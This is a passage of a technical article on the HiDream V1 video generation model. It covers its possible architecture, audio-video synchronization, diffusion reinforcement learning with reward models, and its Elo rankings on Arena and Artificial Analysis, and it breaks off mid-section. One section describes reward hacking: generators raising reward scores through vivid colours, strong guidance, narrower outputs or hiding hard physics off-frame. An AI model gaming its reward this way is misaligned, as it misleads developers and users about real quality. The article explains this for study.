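HiDream.ai could also have brought back an autoencoder for the video model. Text and compressed video can share one token space just as text and pixels can, so a latent model could still be "built on UiT". This seems at least as likely as a pure pixel model, given how much compute generating video directly in pixels would take.

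Outsiders could look for a faint, regular grid in the clips, which would suggest that the model works on pixel patches, since *Iris-3B* found no such grid in its latent model. They would need uncompressed output, because ordinary video files have block patterns of their own. The absence of a grid would prove little if HiDream.ai had added a smoothing layer.

### Adding sound

HiDream.ai describes HiDream V1 as modelling text, video and audio jointly but has not published how it does this. One documented alternative is *SkyReels-V4* (2026), which generates up to 15 seconds of 1080p video with sound at 32 frames a second. Its separate video and audio branches share a text encoder based on a multimodal language model.

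A shared prompt is not enough for synchronization. It may mention that keys hit the floor, but not that they do so 1.4 seconds into the clip. Two-branch models usually pass such information through cross-attention, in which tokens in one branch send queries to tokens in the other. If $v_i$ is a video token and $a_j$ an audio token, one exchange has the form

$$v_i' = v_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W a_j, \qquad a_j' = a_j + \sum_i \beta_{ji}\, U v_i$$

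The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are computed by matching queries with keys, and the learned matrices $W$ and $U$ translate between the branches. The audio token for 1.4 seconds can use information from the video patches that show the keys touching the tiles. In the other direction, a loud clatter in the partly denoised soundtrack can make the picture more likely to show a hard impact. This exchange repeats throughout denoising, so the sound and picture reach their final form together.

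The two branches also need a shared time scale. At 30 frames a second, a video token that merges four frames covers 133 milliseconds, while an audio token may cover much less. Developers can align the two by marking each token's position in seconds instead of by its place in the sequence. If HiDream V1 keeps every frame separate, each video token covers only 33 milliseconds. That might let the model time impacts more precisely, although a token that spans four frames can still encode when something happens within them.

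UiT suggests a simpler arrangement, in which slices of sound become extra generation tokens in the same sequence and ordinary attention connects them to the picture. Sound would add very little computation. Ten seconds of one audio channel at 48,000 samples a second is 480,000 numbers, compared with 1.87 billion for the video. At 100 audio tokens a second, the clip would have 1,000 audio tokens and 612,000 video tokens.

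Because of that imbalance, if every token counted equally in the training error, the model could learn almost nothing about sound and still score well, so developers would have to give audio more weight. In a single network, the same parameters would also have to handle both patches of pixels and slices of sound. With two branches, each has its own parameters and can be whatever size its task requires, and developers can train the video branch on silent footage first. However, a single network can connect picture, sound and text in every layer without special links, and it better fits the word "omnimodal". HiDream.ai's statements are compatible with either design.

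Both differ from adding sound to a finished video. A separate audio model can detect when the keys land and place the clatter at that moment, but the picture can no longer change. For speech, the model must fit a voice to existing lip movements. Adding sound afterward does let a user replace a bad soundtrack without generating the video again, and a developer can switch to a better audio model at any time.

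HiDream.ai doesn't explain how its model accepts video as input, but *SkyReels-V4* also shows one way to do this. It treats generation, editing and filling in missing areas as the same task, with a mask that marks what the model should produce. The model receives the known material and the mask as extra channels alongside the noisy video, which adds no tokens. It receives reference images and clips as additional frames, which make the sequence longer.

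### Measuring synchronization

*VABench* (2025) tests models that generate video with sound from text or an image. It covers both joint models and video generators paired with a separate audio model. It measures timing with an automatic score called Desync. Six professional evaluators also rated clips from three systems on a scale of 1 to 5, to check the benchmark's scores against human judgment. The systems were Google's Veo 3, which generates sound with the picture; Seedance with the audio model MMAudio; and Wan2.2 with ThinkSound.

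The paper reports a strong correlation between its scores and the human ratings, including for synchronization. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers first reduced the results to one win rate per system, so each correlation rests on only three points. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation above 0.95 about one time in ten. It is also hard to isolate the benefit of joint generation, because Veo 3 differs from the other systems in its video model, data and developer as well as in how it produces sound. *VABench* also found that models had trouble combining good timing with realism and a close match to the prompt.

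Measuring delay also misses sounds that are well timed but wrong, such as dropped keys that sound like a wooden block. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) criticizes older metrics for rewarding rigid signal matching over plausible cause and effect, and proposes a language-model judge with 185 prompts about physical events. *AVBench* (2026) instead argues that the question-answering approach in *VABench* and similar benchmarks is expensive to run and gives coarse scores. Each paper is promoting its own replacement, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single synchronization score.

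*Beyond Time Shifts* applied its judge to six models, all older than HiDream V1. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 ranked highest, while LTX-2 was weaker in synchronization. LTX-2 generates picture and sound jointly, as HiDream V1 reportedly does, so joint generation alone does not ensure good synchronization.

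## What the papers show about training with reward models

A diffusion model's ordinary training error adds up small differences across the whole clip. If a clip shows keys sinking into a tiled floor, any viewer would notice the mistake, but it adds little to the error because the keys cover few pixels. Many developers therefore add a later training stage based on judgments of finished clips.

According to HiDream.ai's release on 蕃新聞, the company further trained HiDream V1 with diffusion reinforcement learning, which trains a diffusion model to produce outputs that receive higher scores. The scores came from a reward model, which is trained to score outputs, usually to imitate human judgments. HiDream.ai's reward model scores picture quality, meaning, motion, physical plausibility and sound.

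### Turning preferences into a score

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two clips than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how developers use such choices. For each prompt $c$, they collect a preferred output $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, and train a network $r$ to give the preferred output the higher score. The usual formula for the probability of that preference is

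$$P(x_w \text{ preferred to } x_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l))}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and two points to 88%.

*Identity-GRPO*, a method for keeping several people recognizable in one video, trained its reward model on human-annotated comparisons and artificially distorted clips. The method improved measures of human consistency by up to 18.9% over the models it started from. Developers can also write scoring instructions for an existing vision-language model instead of training a reward model, an option that *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) mentions.

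HiDream.ai has not disclosed which approach it took or how it weights the five qualities, and the weights can change which clip scores higher. For example, one clip might score 0.9 for picture quality and 0.3 for physics, while another scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second clip has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.60. If picture quality counts twice as much as physics, the first clip leads by 0.70 to 0.63, and training favours it despite its worse physics.

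### Raising the odds of better clips

Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision, in which the model takes the prompt and the partly denoised clip and produces a slightly cleaner clip. The model is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that this setting is unusual because the policy is already a strong model when training starts and the reward arrives only after the last denoising step.

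Developers want a high average reward without ruining what the model already does well. In symbols, they maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,c)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward $R$ over prompts and the clips $x$ that the model generates for them. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its behaviour before this stage, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance. *Maximize Your Diffusion* (2025) instead sets a fixed limit on the distance.

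One widely used way to raise $J$ is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became known through the language model DeepSeek-R1. The program generates several clips for one prompt and compares each score $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the clip's advantage. *WorldCompass* (2026) explains that using the group's statistics saves memory because no separate network is needed to predict the expected reward.

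The four clips below are an invented example for the prompt about a man who drops his keys. Their scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.187.

| Clip | What happens | Score | Advantage | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keys fall, bounce and clatter on impact | 0.90 | +1.60 | 25% | 33.7% |
| B | Keys fall well, but the clatter comes late | 0.60 | 0 | 25% | 24.5% |
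| C | Keys drift down slowly | 0.50 | −0.53 | 25% | 22.0% |
| D | Keys sink into the floor | 0.40 | −1.07 | 25% | 19.8% |

The last two columns assume that these are the only clips the model can make, and that one update multiplies each chance by $e^{0.2A_i}$ before rescaling the total to 100%. A real model has a practically endless range of possible clips, so it can't adjust a list of percentages. It changes its parameters in the direction

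$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,k} \mid z_{i,k-1}, c)$$

where $N$ is the number of clips, $K$ is the number of denoising steps and $z_{i,k}$ is clip $i$ after step $k$. This makes every step on the way to clip A more likely and every step on the way to clip D less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update, which the formula leaves out.

All of clip A's steps receive the same credit, although the model may have got the floor right in step 5 and the keys in step 20. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) find that the common practice of applying reinforcement learning throughout denoising takes a lot of computation and often worsens the match with human preferences.

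Normalizing the scores also has a drawback. Four nearly identical clips with scores of 0.503, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498 would receive the same advantages as the clips in the table. Noise in the reward model's scores can therefore change the generator as much as a real improvement would.

The method also needs some randomness. Diffusion models typically use a deterministic sampler, as *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* points out, so the starting noise fixes every later step and there are no probabilities to raise. Developers often solve this by adding a little fresh noise at each step during training. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network's own estimate of the next state is $\mu_\theta$, then

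$$\log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid z_{k-1}, c) = -\frac{\|z_k - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training makes a good randomly sampled step more likely by moving the network's estimate toward it, but users usually get clips from the deterministic sampler. Sheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity In Training Diffusion Models For RLHF*, analyse the resulting gap in reward and derive limits on its size.

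### DMSampler: cheaper clips for training

Reinforcement learning needs new clips throughout training because old ones came from an earlier version of the model. Generating 32 clips for one update, with 50 denoising steps per clip, takes 1,600 runs of the network, or 3,200 with guidance. Each run takes a lot of computation for a long 1080p video.

DMSampler addresses this problem. The paper that introduces it, *Distillation Models are Good Samplers for Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, is on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, which confirms the venue that 智东西 reported. The paper's abstract links to a code page under HiDream.ai's name.

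The method uses distillation to train a fast copy of the model that needs only a few steps. The model being trained runs the most important early steps, which set the layout and broad movement, and the fast copy finishes the clip. Generation therefore takes 4 to 8 steps instead of about 50.

The fast copy soon falls out of date as the main model changes, so DMSampler alternates between two phases. In the first, the main model learns from the rewards. In the second, the fast copy learns to match the improved model. Its training includes high-scoring examples from the first phase so that it doesn't lose the improvements.

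The researchers tested DMSampler on generating images and video from text. They report using much less computing time and getting better results on GenEval, the video benchmark VBench and an OCR test, in which software reads the lettering in a picture. DMSampler also worked with several reinforcement-learning algorithms. The size of the improvement is unclear because the abstract doesn't give the scores or name the models.

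Cutting the number of steps from 50 to between 4 and 8 makes sampling roughly 6 to 12 times faster, if every step takes the same time. Training as a whole speeds up less. If sampling takes 80% of the training time and becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 28% of the original, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. The time spent on distillation reduces the gain further.

*Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already combined the two methods to train an image model, with the aim of giving users a fast generator. DMSampler instead uses the fast copy as a training tool, so HiDream.ai could use it to train a video model that still takes 50 steps to generate each customer's clip.

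*RiDEx* (November 2026) shortens training by testing changes that are likely to affect the reward instead of searching at random. It makes small changes in opposite directions from the same partly denoised image and measures which one raises the reward. On the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached target scores on two measures of predicted human preference 15 and 29 times faster than the established method DiffusionNFT. These figures cover training time to a target, so they are not comparable with DMSampler's saving in steps.

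### DiffusionCompass and EvoID

According to 智东西, DiffusionCompass is a paper at the computer-vision conference ECCV about controlling output quality. That could mean using a reward, a sampling method or a way of filtering outputs. The article gives no experiments or results, so DiffusionCompass does not yet add to the evidence about HiDream V1.

*EvoID* (2026) is much better documented. Its abstract is on the website of CVPR, another computer-vision conference, and the details below come from a summary on the site Paper Notes. The method generates videos of a particular person from a photograph. Models that learn to do this by imitation often produce a "copy-paste" effect, in which the face is accurate but the person hardly moves or moves unnaturally.

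The researchers started with VACE-14B, an open video model, and made two copies of it. A stable copy generates eight clips for each prompt and photograph, and each clip receives a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The program then adds noise to the clips, and both copies estimate the direction $v$ of the path between clip and noise. If the stable copy estimates $v_s$ and the exploring copy $v_e$, their difference is $\Delta = v_e - v_s$. DiffusionNFT, which uses the same construction, trains the exploring copy to reduce

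$$R\,\|v_s + \beta\Delta - v\|^2 + (1-R)\,\|v_s - \beta\Delta - v\|^2$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number. For a single clip, the minimum is at

$$\Delta = \frac{(2R-1)(v - v_s)}{\beta}$$

Training makes the exploring copy more likely to reproduce a clip with a reward of 1 and less likely to reproduce one with a reward of 0, while a clip with a reward of 0.5 doesn't change it. Training then slowly moves the stable copy toward the exploring one. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't need the probability of each denoising step.

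Seven automatic metrics supply part of the reward. Two compare faces, one checks the clip against the text, and the others cover aesthetics, steadiness over time, naturalness and the amount of motion. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL adds an overall judgment. It also shifts the weights toward whichever of identity, text match and quality is weakest in each batch.

The training run was small for a video model. It used 291 faces and 6,400 clips, in 200 updates of 32 clips each. It took about 36 hours on 36 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 12 minutes of one chip's time per clip. The researchers then tested the trained model on 60 cases from OpenS2V-Eval, a public benchmark, and on EvoScore, their own metric based on a language model's judgment.

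| Model | Face similarity | Benchmark total | EvoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Hailuo | 0.577 | 0.653 | 0.588 |
| ViduQ2 | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| EvoID | 0.745 | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| EvoID, also trained on EvoScore | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.718 |

The improvement over VACE-14B is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change a video model substantially with modest resources. The comparison with commercial models is weaker evidence, because faces count heavily in the benchmark total and EvoID was trained directly on two measures of facial similarity. The abstract presents 0.718 as a new record on EvoScore without mentioning that this version was trained to raise EvoScore. It leads ViduQ2 by 0.070, but the version without that training leads by only 0.034, and even that version was trained on a language model's judgments.

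EvoID's experiments did not use HiDream V1, and nothing in DMSampler's abstract or 智东西's account shows that the other two papers tested it either. All three conferences had chosen their papers before HiDream.ai announced the model. EvoID also works on compressed latents, so its results don't show how well the method would work in a Unified Transformer that uses raw pixels. None of the rewards described for EvoID scores sound, and they cover physics only through general judgments of naturalness and realism. HiDream.ai's rewards for sound and physical plausibility therefore remain undocumented.

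### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a generator can raise its score without making better videos. This is called reward hacking. For instance, if a reward model gives slightly higher scores to vivid colours, reinforcement learning may make every clip vivid, since that is easier than correcting how objects fall.

*Guidance Matters* found a bias of this kind in common models of human preference. They favour strong guidance, meaning a large $w$ in

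$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

where $v_c$ and $v_\varnothing$ are the network's estimates with and without the prompt. The paper shows that simply increasing $w$ easily raises the preference scores, so a higher score need not mean a better picture.

Reward hacking can also make outputs more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes image models that settle on a narrow range of high-scoring results, such as a single style. A user who looks at one picture at a time would not notice. *Entropy-Adaptive Diffusion Policy Optimization with Dynamic Step Alignment* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports reduced diversity in models that overfit their rewards, and uses entropy, a measure of randomness, to keep the model exploring.

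EvoID measured some of these trade-offs in video and tested several remedies. The table starts with the original model and adds or changes one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Benchmark total | EvoScore |
|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B, no reinforcement learning | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Seven metrics, equal weights | 0.685 | 0.627 |
| Frozen teacher added | 0.706 | 0.663 |
| Preset weights instead of equal ones | 0.715 | 0.664 |
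| Language-model judge added to the reward | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| Weights that adapt during training | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| EvoScore added to the reward | 0.687 | 0.718 |

The frozen teacher is Wan2.1. A penalty keeps the exploring copy's estimates close to Wan2.1's, so that training for reward doesn't damage the model's general abilities. This penalty raised both scores. A second penalty keeps the model close to its own starting point, but the table doesn't show its effect separately.

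Adding the language-model judge raised EvoScore by 0.011 and lowered the benchmark total by 0.030. Adaptive weights recovered 0.019 of that loss and raised EvoScore slightly more. With only 60 test cases, some of these small differences may be due to chance.

The last row looks most like reward hacking. Once EvoScore became part of the reward, it rose by 0.036, while the benchmark total fell by 0.017 and face similarity by 0.070. *EvoID*'s summary on Paper Notes gives a more favourable explanation, that the model copied the photograph less rigidly in exchange for natural movement. This is plausible, because a face that turns and speaks should match a still photograph less closely. But the automatic scores can't settle the question, since one was the training target and the other is higher when faces change less. People would need to compare clips from the two versions without knowing which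 was which.

A reward for physical plausibility could have the same problem. A generator could avoid penalties by moving objects less or by placing a difficult collision outside the frame. It might also learn to use slow motion, which many viewers find attractive but which makes gravity look weaker. HiDream.ai's reward model combines physical plausibility with aesthetic preference, so the two could conflict. The company has not published results from before and after this training. To show that the training improved the physics, HiDream.ai would need a measure not used in the reward, such as the speed of a falling object tracked from frame to frame.

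## How people voted in blind comparisons

Blind comparisons, in which people see clips without the models' names and choose the one they like better, are more informative than a company's reward model, which can only imitate human preferences. The websites Artificial Analysis and Arena run such comparisons continuously. On launch day, 凤凰网科技 reported that HiDream V1 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis for image-to-video with audio. It ranked eighth on Arena for image-to-video. HiDream.ai concluded that the model had joined the world's first tier.

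### Two sites that both count votes

On Arena, a visitor sees two anonymous clips made from the same image and votes for the better one. Its image-to-video ranking grew from 33 models and 396,333 votes on 10 February 2026 to 51 models and 2,699,223 votes by 1 December.

HiDream.ai's release on 蕃新聞 contrasts Arena's user votes with Artificial Analysis, which it says runs standardized, reproducible benchmark tests. A day later, 司库财经 repeated the contrast and treated the two results as supporting each other, describing Arena as close to users' experience and Artificial Analysis as a professional assessment.

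Artificial Analysis also ranks video models by votes. The August 2026 version of its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* says that people compare videos generated from the same input image and choose the one they prefer. By 26 October, the firm had renamed the ranking *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, and the page said that only "validated private evaluators" vote on clips with audio. It doesn't explain how the firm selects them.

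Three months before HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 launched, the Chinese outlet 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), on HiDream.ai's commercial image model, correctly explained that Artificial Analysis ranks image models using anonymous comparisons, user votes and Elo ratings.

The word "standardized" is partly justified, because giving every model the same images makes the comparison fairer. Selected evaluators may also watch more carefully than casual visitors, and they are harder for a company's fans to outnumber. But each vote still records a preference. If most people like warm lighting or graceful slow motion, models that produce them will do better on both sites. Agreement between the sites is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between a vote and a physical measurement would be.

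### From votes to ratings

Both sites publish Elo ratings, which are scores computed from pairwise votes. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the same one used to train reward models, but in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Models with equal ratings are expected to split the votes evenly, while a model with a 100-point lead is expected to get 64% of them and one with a 400-point lead 91%. These predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating wouldn't change them, and each site has to choose a reference point for its scale.

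Chess federations update a player's rating after each game. Leaderboards for AI models usually fit all the ratings at once, by choosing the values that maximize

$$\sum_{A,B} W_{AB} \log P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

where $W_{AB}$ is the number of times A beat B. A model that wins half its votes against strong opponents therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak opponents. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they share.

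The rating is uncertain because a different set of voters would have given somewhat different answers. On a February 2026 page, Arena (2026) names bootstrapping as its method for estimating this uncertainty. A program draws votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates the ratings. It does this many times, and the spread of the results gives the error margin. The page's win-rate charts leave out ties, so the percentages below are best read as shares of the votes that produced a winner.

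### Tenth place on Arena

HiDream V1 ranks tenth, with 1,457 points, in the 1 December table from Arena (2026). The last column of the table below applies the Elo formula to its rating and those of selected rivals.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Expected votes for HiDream V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1,510 | 42% |
| 2 | Kling 4.0 | 1,498 | 44% |
| 3 | MiniMax H3 | 1,495 | 45% |
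| 4 | Seedance 2.5, 720p | 1,495 | 45% |
| 6 | Wan 3.0 | 1,483 | 46% |
| 8 | SkyReels V4 | 1,477 | 47% |
| 9 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,466 | 49% |
| 10 | HiDream V1 | 1,457 | – |
| 11 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5, 720p | 1,453 | 51% |
| 12 | FLUX 3 Video | 1,451 | 51% |
| 15 | Grok Imagine Video, 720p | 1,410 | 57% |

The leader should win about 58% of its comparisons with HiDream V1. That is a real advantage, but someone who compared the two a dozen times could easily prefer HiDream V1. HiDream V1 and the eleventh-place model are nearly even, at 50.6%.

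Small gaps take many votes to confirm. If the true share of votes differs from one half by $d$, the standard error after $n$ direct comparisons is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so $d$ equals two standard errors when $n = 1/d^2$. That is about 175 votes for the gap to the leader and about 30,000 for the four points between tenth and eleventh place.

An earlier Arena table, undated but published by 30 October, includes vote counts and error margins. HiDream V1 was seventh, with 1,456 ± 8 points from 6,488 votes. The model in eighth place had 1,456 ± 4 points from 137,459 votes.

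Arena also gives a range of possible ranks, which for HiDream V1 was sixth to tenth. The range follows from the error margins, which put HiDream V1's score between 1,448 and 1,464. Five models had intervals entirely above this one, so its best plausible rank was sixth. Four others had intervals that overlapped with it, and if all four were better, it would be tenth. The table is therefore good evidence that voters preferred the top five to HiDream V1, but it doesn't establish the order of the next five. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings from a Chinese technology site, advises readers to treat differences within the error margin as ties.

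### Why it fell from eighth to tenth

HiDream V1 ranked eighth at launch and had risen to seventh in the earlier table, but by December it was tenth. Two newcomers, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Kling 4.0, had taken the top two places, which seems to explain only two of the three places it lost.

The third newcomer is SkyReels V4, in eighth place, whose developer doesn't appear in the earlier table. The number of models rose from 48 to 51 between the two tables, which matches three additions. HiDream V1 fell in the ranking because the competition grew. Its own rating rose by one point, so there is no sign that voters liked it less.

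The rise from eighth to seventh was probably just as unimportant. HiDream V1 may have passed Grok Imagine Video 1.5, which it was tied with in October, and a few hundred votes could reverse the order of two models that close.

Leading models also fall quickly in rank. In February, a model from xAI led Arena with 1,402 points. It was very probably Grok Imagine Video at 720p, which ranked fifteenth in December with 1,410 points. Based on the December ratings, HiDream V1 would beat it in 57% of comparisons.

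HiDream V1's placing at launch may have been based on few votes. According to IT之家, Arena lists a new model only after it has received a certain number, but HiDream.ai didn't say how many HiDream V1 had. Early ratings sometimes change a lot. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported preliminary image-to-video ratings of 1,454 for Seedance 2.0 and 1,444 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. By December, Seedance had risen 25 points to 1,479, while HappyHorse had barely changed, at 1,443. HiDream V1's rating was steady between the two later tables.

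People must have voted on HiDream V1 on or before the day it was announced, when the public could not yet use it. Neither site's table shows whether the company later changed the model, or whether customers get the version and settings that people voted on.

### What fourth place on Artificial Analysis meant

HiDream.ai's release lists the model as fourth on Artificial Analysis but omits its rating and number of votes. Without the rating, readers can't tell whether the model was nearly tied for first or far behind.

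In Artificial Analysis's August table, from shortly before the launch, Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191 points, followed by MiniMax H3 with 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash with 1,182. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was fourth with 1,111, 71 points below third place. The Elo formula predicts that third place would win 60% of its comparisons with fourth. Only 27 points separated fourth place from tenth.

A new model could have entered that table in fourth place with any rating from 1,112 to 1,181. Seedance 2.0 would beat a model rated 1,112 61% of the time, but one rated 1,181 only 51% of the time. The gap in September may have been different, because Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 had come out by then and could have joined the ranking.

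By 26 October, the top seven models in Artificial Analysis's new table had between 1,121 and 1,140 points, with error margins of 15 to 18. The site gave a range of possible ranks for each model, which extended down to sixth place for the top two and to seventh for the other five. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 was fourth, only eight points behind the leader, a difference that implies it would win 49% of comparisons between the two. The first clear gap was between seventh place and eighth, where the model had 1,086 points.

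HiDream V1 was probably absent from the October table. No row has its name or a release date in September. Six of the 23 rows have no model name, but their release months match those of models with open weights, such as MiniMax H3 and MAGI-2 Preview. Artificial Analysis had reorganized the ranking since August and was promising a "more comprehensive model selection" in the next version, so the absence doesn't show that the firm removed HiDream V1, for poor results or any other reason.

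The reorganization also means that ratings from the two tables can't be compared. In August, Seedance 1.5 Pro had exactly 1,000 points and no error margin, which suggests that the other models were rated relative to it. In October, the reference model was Kling 3.0 Pro. Changing only the reference model would have moved every rating by the same amount, but Kling 3.0 Pro fell 72 points, from 1,072 to 1,000, while PixVerse V6 fell 41, from 1,065 to 1,024.

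The number of votes for Seedance 2.0 also fell, from 15,007 in August to 2,799 in October, so Artificial Analysis seems to have recalculated the ratings from a smaller or newer set of votes. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* now lists version 2.1 of the image-to-video ranking, for which the October page had announced new prompts. A rating from that version would also need to be compared with rivals' ratings from the same version.

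HiDream V1's rivals kept changing places on Artificial Analysis, as they did on Arena. On 25 November, 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) reported that MAGI-2, from the Chinese company Sand.ai, had taken first place there for image-to-video, ahead of Seedance 2.5. A preview version had been sixth in August. The article is enthusiastic about MAGI-2, but its text gives no rating or error margin and doesn't specify whether this was the ranking with audio. Seven models had been nearly tied in October, so a very small lead could have been enough for first place.

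### The sites can disagree

HiDream V1's Arena rating is not a reliable substitute for the missing rating, because the two sites sometimes give very different results for the same pair of models. In August, Seedance 2.0 led SkyReels V4 by 107 points on Artificial Analysis, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 65% in their comparisons. On Arena in December, its lead was a negligible two points.

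The two sites' results may differ because the developers updated a model in the meantime or because the sites used different settings. The voters or the images could also explain the difference, since people who upload their own photographs to Arena may care about different things than evaluators who work through a fixed set of test images. HiDream V1's place among the top models on one site doesn't show how far it is from them on the other.

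Sound is another possible cause. Artificial Analysis ranks models separately for clips with and without audio, and the order differs. In August, Gemini Omni Flash was first without audio and third with it, while SpaceXAI's older Grok model was fifth and eleventh.

Arena ranks models with and without sound together. In December, Google's Veo 3 ranked 23rd with audio and 33rd without. The earlier table doesn't name models, but its order matches December's once the three newcomers are removed, which implies ratings of about 1,331 with audio and 1,258 without. If so, sound added roughly 70 points to Veo 3's rating, equivalent to winning about 60% of votes against the silent version. The difference is almost the same for the faster version of Veo 3.

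Generating sound probably helps HiDream V1 in comparisons with silent models, even if its sound is mediocre. The advantage should be much smaller against its closest rivals, most of which also generate sound. Resolution could also affect the votes. Arena marks the Seedance and newer Grok entries as 720p but gives no resolution for HiDream V1, so viewers may have compared some of its clips with less detailed ones.

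### What voters were not asked

In the release on 蕃新聞, HiDream.ai's chief technology officer, Ting Yao, calls the two placings an interim validation of the company's native omnimodal approach. The votes can't support that, since they compare finished clips. A clip may be better because of the network's design, its training data, the reward training or the language model that wrote the detailed plan. For the same reason, SkyReels V4's ranking above HiDream V1 in December doesn't prove that generating picture and sound in two separate branches, as SkyReels V4 does, is better.

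Both launch rankings also cover only image-to-video. In text-to-video, the model must generate the people and setting from the prompt alone, so HiDream V1's planner would have more to do. A model's rank in one task is only a rough guide to its rank in the other. When *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* compared the results on Artificial Analysis, HappyHorse-1.0 led both text-to-video rankings and silent image-to-video, but Seedance 2.0 led image-to-video with sound.

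HiDream V1 also accepts video as input, but the two placings don't measure how well it uses that input. Artificial Analysis and Arena both rank video editing separately. A model could animate a photograph well and still change a person's face when asked only to replace the background.

The placings also don't show how well the model handles its longest clips, because the tables don't give the length of the videos people watched, which may have been about five seconds or twenty. Longer clips leave more time for a face to change or a door to move to another wall. They would also be a better test of HiDream.ai's claim that the model chooses a suitable duration, if the site lets it choose.

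Physical accuracy is the hardest quality to find in a rating, because voters give one answer for the whole clip. Suppose physics decides one vote in ten, and a model with perfect physics wins all of those and half of the rest. Its share would be

$$0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.55$$

which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. That is almost as much as the 38 points between HiDream V1 and MiniMax H3 on Arena. But a model could gain the same 35 points with more attractive faces, and the rating would look identical.

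Training with a reward model, as HiDream.ai did, should produce good results in preference votes whether or not falling objects accelerate at the right rate. A viewer may not notice that keys take 0.6 seconds to fall one metre instead of 0.45, especially while watching an actor's face.

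## What journalists found when they tried it

The Chinese outlet AI科技评论 (AI Technology Review) measured clips frame by frame, which can catch timing errors that a voter would miss. It published its test on 17 September, two days after the launch, and 雷峰网 republished it on 30 September. 智东西 ran six trials of its own, judged them by eye, and published them on 18 September.

### Three scenes and three models

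AI科技评论's testers gave HiDream V1, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 the same three image-to-video tasks: a cook setting wine alight in a wok, a drummer finishing a performance, and a can of cola. For each task, the models received the same reference image and Chinese prompt, with sound on and a target length of 10 seconds. The testers wanted to see whether effects followed their causes. In the cola scene, for example, the fizz should not start before the ring pull opens, and the drink should slosh like a liquid.

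The three platforms delivered quite different files.

| Model | Platform | Resolution | Frames per second | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream V1 | HiHarness | 1920×1080 | 30 | 10.07 s (wok, cola), 7.93 s (drummer) |
| Seedance 2.5 | Jimeng | 1280×720 | 24 | 8.00 s |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax Design | 2560×1440 | 24 | 7.96 s |

Seedance's files carried a label of 60 frames a second, but the spacing of the frames showed a true rate of 24.

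Some of these differences may come from the platforms. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 can generate up to 30 seconds in one pass, so 8 seconds is far below its limit. The low resolution may not be the model's limit either. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) compared the two rivals in August using a Seedance tool that offered 720p output, and therefore warned readers not to attribute every difference in sharpness to the underlying model.

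The testers also left each platform's usual prompt processing on and described the result as a comparison of products. This helps customers, who will use the whole product, but it does not separate the planner's contribution from the video generator's.

### Wine, sound and flame

In the wok scene, the cook throws a ladle of cooking wine into a hot wok. The wine sizzles loudly and orange-blue flames rise. He then tosses noodles, red pepper and scallions three times, tips them into an empty white bowl as the flames die down, and taps the ladle on the rim.

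AI科技评论 timed the main events from the start of each clip:

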